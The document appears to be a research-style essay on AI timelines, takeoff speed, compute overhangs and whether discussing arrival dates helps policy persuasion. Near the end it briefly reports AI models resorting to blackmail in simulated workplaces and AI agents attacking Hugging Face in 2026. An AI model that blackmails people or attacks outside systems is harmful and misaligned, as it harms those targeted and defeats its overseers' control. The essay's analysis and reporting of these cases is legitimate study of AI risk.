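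*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) roughly estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Each year of waiting would add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar hazards. Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, might add much more, so the paper doesn't conclude that a longer delay is always better. The benefit of an extra year also depends on how much alignment research people do in it, so a year without any would not lower the risk from AI, and a year with twice as many researchers might lower it further.

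Forethought's estimates of the value of a future without an AI takeover come from two people, Mia and Will. Each estimated the chances of avoiding four problems: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and failures to reflect well or reach good compromises. They multiplied these chances to get a rough probability of a near-best future.

| Full automation of AI research | Mia | Will |
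|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. That narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but doesn't change the order.)

The middle date does best partly because, in Mia's estimates, a later date makes a decisive American advantage less dangerous but also less likely. China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals rises from 10% in the 2027 case to 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. If China gains it, the chance of extreme concentration of power is about 50%, whatever the date. If the United States gains it instead, the risk of a coup falls from 22% in the 2027 case to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because a later takeoff is likely to be slower and the world better prepared.

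These numbers let us separate the date from which country leads. If the United States were certain to gain a decisive advantage, the date would still matter, because the risk of a coup falls by about two thirds between 2027 and 2045. Mia's estimate of the risk if China gains the advantage is the same at every date, so in that case the risk of a coup gives no reason to care about the date.

The estimates are too rough to support much more than that. Will's final figures are between a fifth and a third of Mia's. Mia describes the inputs for three of the four problems as "illegible guesses", and Will was particularly unsure about the chance of avoiding failures of reflection or compromise. Both at first expected later arrival to be better, and changed their minds partly because they realized they had underestimated how much more likely a Chinese lead would become. They consider the figures less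 important than the general point that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what kind of future would follow.

Forethought also gives a reason why early AI might be easier to align. Today's models learn about human values from human text, so developers may find it easier to train them to act on those values than to train a system that learned from scratch to win strategy games. An early superintelligence is especially likely to come from today's approach. This would support the pattern in the foundation's example, where alignment is more often tractable if AI arrives early.

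But Forethought thinks the risk of a takeover is probably lower if AI arrives late, because it expects more safety research, more general knowledge and a slower takeoff by then. So an early date may suggest a more favorable type of AI but less preparation for it.

Getting the overall direction wrong could be worse than ignoring the date. Suppose the foundation's chances really are 80% and 20%, but it believes they are reversed. It would then campaign if AI were early and use today's methods if AI were late. Its expected payoff would be 1, half of what it would get by campaigning without learning the date.

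### Would later AI take off faster or slower?

Another commenter, Jack R, asked Wentworth whether his timelines affected his views on takeoff speed. Wentworth replied that the two are correlated because other facts, such as the properties of the first architecture to take off, influence both. He advised asking about those facts, or about takeoff speed itself. People who have tried to work out the correlation disagree even about its direction.

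Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. One reason was that short timelines would leave less of a "compute overhang", which is existing computing power that nobody is yet using for the most advanced AI. If developers suddenly start using it, AI can improve abruptly, even if no one makes more chips.

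*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar can buy doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, if AI developers stopped work for ten years while chipmakers carried on, the same budget would then buy 16 times as much computing power. The first developer to resume could scale up very quickly.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this argument in more detail, although its two writers didn't fully accept the argument. They add that coordination may be easier now, while there are only a handful of leading developers, all of which were Western when the paper was written. They agree that late arrival followed by a slow takeoff would be even safer, but argue that it is less likely. It could therefore be worth giving up time now for more time during takeoff, when researchers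 could study very powerful systems.

Commenters tried to put numbers on this trade. One guessed that a pause might gain six months now but lose three months during takeoff, which would be worthwhile only if a month of takeoff were worth less than two months now. Another thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, so the pause would lose far more than it gained. A third objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can bring AGI forward without getting the slow takeoff it hoped for.

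Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AGI arrives later. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. Forethought thinks the faster of these processes will probably be automated earlier, so an early takeoff is likely to depend on software and a late one on expanding chip production. It also argues that if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AGI will come later and progress after it will be slower.

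Simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also support this. In some of them, the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research was strong enough that each doubling of AI's boost to research took at most about 70% as long as the one before. This happened in 17% of all simulations and in 35% of those in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027.

Some of that correlation comes from the modellers' assumption that AI's coding ability and its judgement about research would tend to improve at related rates. Kokotajlo, who worked on the model, wasn't sure that shorter timelines mean a faster takeoff. Part of him thought takeoff should be extremely fast if AGI came late, because vast amounts of computing power would have built up by then and the first methods to succeed would use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

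### How both sides could be right

In Davidson's model, an early date can suggest either a fast or a slow takeoff. He defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them, so his takeoff starts earlier than one measured from human-level research ability.

In his model, if AGI is easy to build, it comes earlier and takeoff is faster. When he lowered his central estimate of the computation needed to train AGI by a factor of 100,000, his chance of a takeoff lasting under three years rose from about 50% to 70%. But if the difficulty stays the same, a faster takeoff means AGI comes later, because AI starts to speed up research later. Making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years.

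Some invented dates show how these effects combine:

| | Four-year takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | 2030 | 2033 |
| AGI is hard to build | 2045 | 2048 |

Suppose takeoff usually lasts two years if AGI is easy to build and four years if it is hard. Someone who learns only that AGI will arrive by 2033 should then expect a fast takeoff. But someone who already knows that AGI is easy to build should expect a slow takeoff if they learn that it will arrive in 2030 rather than 2033.

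The reason for a delay also matters for the compute overhang. If AGI arrives in 2045 because the research was hard, developers may have used each new generation of chips as it appeared. If it arrives in 2045 because governments banned large training runs while chipmakers kept expanding production, a lot of computing power could be unused when the ban ends. Forethought's slow takeoff is more plausible in the first case, and the jump that worried Altman is more plausible in the second. Kokotajlo's argument could apply to both, since even chips already in use could do much more with better algorithms.

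*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* casts doubt on the idea that developers can slow takeoff by using up spare computing power early. It treats undiscovered software improvements as the largest overhang. In this model, if takeoff begins before investment in AI has reached its maximum, as it might on short timelines, increasing investment makes takeoff much faster. If investment has already reached its maximum, increasing it earlier would not have changed takeoff's top speed.

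### Evidence that could settle the dispute

It would help to know the size of the hardware overhang, meaning how much computing power AI companies could add quickly. The overhang is small today if they already use nearly all advanced chips for their best models. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI predicts that growth in computing power will slow because the largest projects take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, has a lead time of four to five years. Slower growth would limit how much hardware could build up during a later pause, but companies might still finish the data centres they had already started.

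A long pause by several leading developers would be a more direct test. If their first models after the pause caught up with the old trend, unused computing power would be a likely explanation. If they stayed behind the trend by about the length of the pause, there was probably little unused computing power. A pause by only one company would be a weaker test, because that company could catch up by copying its competitors. OpenAI has since promised to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", a noticeable change from its earlier argument for short timelines.

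Researchers could also test how far AI can speed up progress without more hardware by keeping a research team's computing power fixed, giving it better AI assistants and measuring how quickly it makes algorithms more efficient. If each improvement came sooner than the last, that would support Forethought's view that early AI could take off quickly through software alone. If progress stalled until the team received more chips, spare computing power would matter more, and there would be more reason to worry about letting it build up.

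## What discussion of dates costs and what it achieves

The claim that arrival dates get more discussion than they deserve is partly about how people spend time and money, so in principle someone could test it by counting hours, posts and grants. Nobody seems to have done this systematically, and both sides rely mostly on their own impressions and a few partial counts.

### How much attention dates get

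Brundage's guess that capable people had collectively spent dozens of years on timelines, or possibly thousands, is the closest thing to an overall estimate. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, he admitted that he wasn't sure how much people were investing in the subject at the time, so he was deliberately vague about how much less they should invest, if less at all.

Delaney wrote in 2026 that people had paid far more attention to which arrival dates are likely than to the dates at which their work would do the most good, though he gave no figures. People who agree completely about the likely dates can still disagree about which dates to prepare for. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AI. Delaney suggested that for this person, a typical catastrophe might happen at a date by which AI had only a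 20% chance of arriving. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely might prefer to prepare for late arrival, because humanity has a better chance if AI arrives late. After weighing these and other considerations, Delaney tentatively favoured preparing for a date by which AI has about a 30% chance of arriving.

The forum LessWrong, which has hosted much of the debate about timelines, labels posts by subject. In August 2026, 20,017 posts had the label "AI". The totals for some narrower labels were:

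| Label | Posts | Compared with all AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying the internal workings of AI models) | 1,493 | 7.5% |
| AI governance | 1,132 | 5.7% |
| AI control (using AI safely even if it is misaligned) | 771 | 3.9% |
| AI timelines | 552 | 2.8% |
| AI takeoff | 413 | 2.1% |

Dates don't dominate the forum by this measure. There are about a third more posts on timelines than on takeoff, though someone who thinks takeoff speed matters more might still think takeoff should have more posts. LessWrong's *AI Timelines* page defines the subject broadly, to include predictions of when AI will pass a particular test as well as when it will reach human level. The site has no label for alignment difficulty, so these counts can't show whether that subject gets less attention than dates.

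The number of posts is also a poor measure of how much time people spend discussing timelines. A post with fifty thousand readers counts the same as one with fifty, and people can argue about dates in the comments on a post about any subject. When someone asked where people discuss timelines too much, Elmore named AI safety Twitter, the Effective Altruism Forum and parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which are covered by a count of LessWrong posts.

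Figures for money are even less specific. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and that they and others in their circles have put thousands of person-years into it. These figures cover forecasts on every subject, with no separate figure for AI dates. The author worked from funders' spreadsheets and agreed to correct the post when one organisation said it had never received the millions attributed to it.

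A proper test would record how many hours people spend on dates, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and other questions, in conversation and in print, and which decisions changed as a result. Delaney proposed measuring how much of the field's effort goes into preparing for different arrival dates. One of his readers suggested rating each kind of project by how much good it could do for each range of arrival dates, then comparing the ratings with current effort to find the gaps.

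Conversation about dates could easily take more time than research on them. If 2,000 people in AI safety each spent an hour a week talking about dates, they would use about 100,000 hours a year, equivalent to 50 people working full time. How much is lost depends on what they would otherwise have done, since an hour taken from safety research is a greater loss than an hour taken from gossip about the latest model.

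### Why people like talking about dates

Elmore thinks people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game in which they can have the right answer. In the post against funding forecasting, a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold similarly says that moving the odds on an AI question from 57% to 53% can feel like improving the world's understanding when it is mainly fun.

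Dates are also easy to argue about, because anyone can state one in a few words and everyone eventually finds out who was right. Alignment difficulty has no agreed unit, and by the time anyone can score a forecast of takeoff speed, it may be too late to use the result. Greenblatt says he writes about dates partly because it is quick, which fits this explanation. But dates could be a popular subject for these reasons and still deserve the attention.

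A commenter, calebp, replied to Elmore that much of the discussion in the places she named has little bearing on decisions, whether or not it is about timelines. If that is right, persuading people at a party to argue about takeoff speed instead would achieve little. Elmore answered that the worst cases were policy and career advice for technical safety researchers, where people do have decisions to make.

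She objects to how people use timelines in career decisions. Some people who ask her for advice say their timelines obviously rule out a PhD, as if they could have no impact until they finished it. She thinks a PhD student can have authority, a flexible job and time to organise other students. These people may be right about timelines but wrong about when a PhD starts to be useful.

Forecasters also now study more than dates. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, had been frustrated that AI forecasting concentrated on when AGI would arrive, but by April 2025 he thought this had improved over the previous year or two. He praised Epoch AI's work and *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published that month, which describes in detail what the world might look like if AGI came soon. Elmore exempted *AI 2027* from her criticism. The AI Futures Project now models takeoff as well as dates,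 so some work on "timelines" addresses a question that critics want forecasters to study.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, defended the field in a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The institute says it has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised US national security officials, but most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much difference this work made.

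In one public example, forecasters in an institute tournament expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those tests did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. The funder Coefficient Giving told the institute that these results had played a part in its decision to invite proposals for better tests. The expected date was relevant, but the funder also learned that it needed different evidence.

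### Brundage changes his mind

A date can persuade other people to act even if it doesn't help someone choose their own project. In 2022, Brundage thought this use of timeline research was largely exhausted, but he had changed his mind by October 2024, when he left OpenAI. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that most policymakers won't act unless a situation seems urgent to them, so if it is urgent, or could become so, someone has to explain why in a way they find credible. His example was COVID, which followed many warnings about preparing for a pandemic.

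Brundage still thought that many of the necessary policies were fairly independent of the exact timeline. Both views can be right. In the first foundation example, learning the date wouldn't have changed the decision to campaign for a slowdown. But if the foundation was lobbying an official who would support the slowdown only after learning that AI might come early, evidence about the date could help the campaign a great deal.

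Brundage's plans in the same essay seem to have depended on timelines more than his general statement suggests. He expected dozens of companies to have AI systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within the next few years at most. That left little time to set up entirely new institutions, so he was particularly interested in using existing legal powers and in how the EU would apply its AI Act. If he had expected those systems in twenty years, he would have had more reason to work on new institutions.

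Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage hoped to be more effective outside the industry, because people often dismiss warnings as hype when they come from AI companies. He wanted to combine measurements and projections of AI's abilities with analysis of what particular policies would do. But he recognised that even very rigorous forecasts might bring only slow action. He was interested in why some dangers, such as pandemics and the rise of Hitler, had or hadn't seemed urgent at the time.

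Persuasion may require much less precision than planning. Suppose an official would support new safety rules if they thought there was more than a 10% chance of dangerous AI within five years, but currently puts the chance at 2%. Convincing evidence of either a 20% or a 50% chance would win their support, though the difference could matter a lot to a researcher considering a five-year project. Brundage's argument is therefore a reason to publish good evidence that AI could come soon, but gives little reason to keep debating whether it will come in 2029 or 2032.

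### Panic, quibbles and investors

Levin made a point similar to Brundage's in his reply to Elmore. He said that people who have followed AI for years may already expect very powerful systems within the decade, but most of those who might take the most important actions do not. He added that forecasts grounded in evidence had already drawn attention to AGI from people, including some in governments, who would otherwise have concentrated on other problems. Todd likewise said that he wrote his articles on short timelines for the wider world, which mostly hadn't heard the arguments. He used the term "AGI" because outsiders knew it, though he thought strategists should usually discuss specific abilities and effects instead.

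Elmore agreed that not everyone knew enough yet, but doubted that timelines were a good way to convince them. She thought timelines created panic and encouraged people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the main evidence. She also thought that many warnings that superintelligence was coming left people to work out what it meant for them and what they could do. Another commenter, Denis, drew a comparison with the tobacco and climate debates, in which opponents of regulation had used uncertainty as a reason to delay.

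Levin replied that forecasts only sometimes cause panic, and that a specific scenario might instead help people who feel that AI is "vaguely inevitable" and that nothing can be done. Some models also produce later dates than people hear from AI companies or at Bay Area parties, so they could calm an audience as well as alarm it. But he agreed that there were many other ways to reach people and that perhaps more of the effort should go into those.

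The commenter titotal raised two further worries. Investors who hear that powerful AI is close, but don't hear enough about the danger, may put more money into building it. And advocates whose early dates turn out wrong may not be taken seriously next time.

Ben West worried about investors before he published a paper on AI progress, but he later said those fears hadn't really come true. He thought very few people sincerely expected AI powerful enough to impose a global dictatorship within five years and weren't frightened by it. Venture capitalists who heard the milder message that AI companies would earn far more money seemed to want to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, partly because most couldn't afford to invest in the largest AI companies. He also noticed no jump in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price when the paper came out. West acknowledged that the people who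 contacted him were probably not typical, so their reactions are weak evidence about the investors who matter most.

The risk to an advocate's credibility is easier to calculate. Kokotajlo thought AI was most likely to match top human experts in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. An advocate who told officials only "2028" would have a 73% chance of appearing wrong by 2029, even if Kokotajlo's distribution was accurate. Saying "there is about a one in four chance by 2028" would be safer, but it might sound less urgent.

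In November 2025, a LessWrong writer described another way to avoid naming a year. Many laypeople didn't quite believe that AGI was a particular number of years away, because almost any number sounded too short. They became convinced that AI safety was worth worrying about when the writer said instead that computers were only about 40 years old and that, at this rate of progress, AGI would almost certainly arrive in their lifetime. This is only one person's account of their conversations. A reader who planned to try the same approach noted that it leaves out a second step, explaining why work has to start now.

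"In your lifetime" also implies a different date depending on the listener's age. The writer meant before 2080, which a 25-year-old might well live to see, but a 75-year-old senator would take it to mean a much earlier date. The phrase makes the danger personal without a debate about 2030 or 2035, but the senator can't tell from it whether a law that takes five years to pass would be too late.

### Tests of what persuades people

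Menon and Zhang tested whether nearer dates alarm people more. In a March 2024 survey, they randomly assigned some Americans to read that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that the breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. The researchers concluded that beliefs about the risks of automation are hard to change, and questioned the assumption that making a threat feel closer builds support for regulation.

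This is better evidence than recollections of conversations, because the researchers chose at random who saw which date. But the study concerns jobs, and people may react differently to the danger of losing control of AI. The respondents may also have read "2026" without believing it. Brundage argued that urgency has to be explained credibly, and a short text that mentions expert predictions may not be enough. The result therefore gives more reason to avoid simply announcing early dates than to avoid presenting the evidence for them.

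A longer event in March 2026 changed minds, though it focused on the danger of AI rather than when it would arrive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares surveys of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

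These people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so one can't predict from the numbers how most voters or officials would react. But the difference between newcomers and experts fits Levin and Todd's view that arguments stale to one audience can still persuade another. It also supports Elmore's view that advocates can persuade people by focusing on the danger.

People may support a policy without changing their estimate of the risk. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that, in a first round of tests, respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about future AI catastrophes. The researchers had tried to make people worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers rewrote the message to use OpenAI's attack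 on Hugging Face, whose full extent had since become public.

### What moved people in 2025 and 2026

Advocates took both forecasts and demonstrations to policymakers during this period. Seifert, in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, describes someone urging him to use *AI 2027* and similar work to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years. He thought this would backfire because it assumes that people respond to pressure in much the same way. He would rather advocates made themselves useful to policymakers. *Best practices already exist* reports that its advocates used Anthropic's paper on "agentic misalignment" in most of their presentations to policymakers. The paper showed AI models resorting to blackmail and other harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces. An official could understand this result without accepting any forecast of when AGI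 would arrive.

The public was concerned about AI before the incidents of summer 2026. In a survey early that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that this concern crossed party lines. Among people with jobs, 41% were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, and 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. In June, the poll in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and its choice of alternatives may have influenced the answers, but the poll took place before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain this support for regulation.

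Institutions' actions are easier to connect to incidents than to forecast dates. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the security incidents, and OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. There is no comparably clear public case of a government acting because of a forecast date. This may partly be because a forecast's influence is less likely to be recorded. A regulator can name an incident in a letter, while an official who has read *AI 2027* may become more receptive to a proposal without ever citing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says *AI 2027* is also the basis for popular YouTube videos, which could have prepared viewers to take later incidents more seriously.

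Amodei's essay of September 2026 is hard to attribute to one kind of evidence. He called for the industry to slow down after the summer's incidents, when Claude was also doing a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's research. The White House accord followed later that month, so it is plausible that the essay, the incidents or both helped bring it about, but the timing doesn't show how much either contributed. Wiblin is a clearer case of dates changing someone's mind, since he named shorter timelines among his reasons for favouring extra time. But he had studied AI risk for years, so his change of mind is weak evidence of what would persuade a legislator who had not.

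Some writers think concern will grow without a deliberate effort to create urgency. *Warning shots* disputes the common belief that governments will act only after an AI catastrophe. It reports that concern has risen for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, and suggests that job losses could also create the political will to stop AI. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* argues that substantial regulation will probably come by default, so effective altruists should concentrate on making it thoughtful and well targeted. If that is right, an hour spent drafting good rules could do more than an hour spent persuading officials that AGI is close.

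But the June poll doesn't show that effective regulation is coming. Voters already preferred mandatory standards, yet the main federal measure that followed was a voluntary accord. Brundage's case for explaining the urgency still applies if officials haven't gone further because other concerns seem more pressing. If they already feel as much urgency as they can, as Seifert believes, another forecast will help less than a workable proposal. Advocates could test which is true by giving similar officials the same proposal, some with evidence about timelines and some without, and recording what they do.
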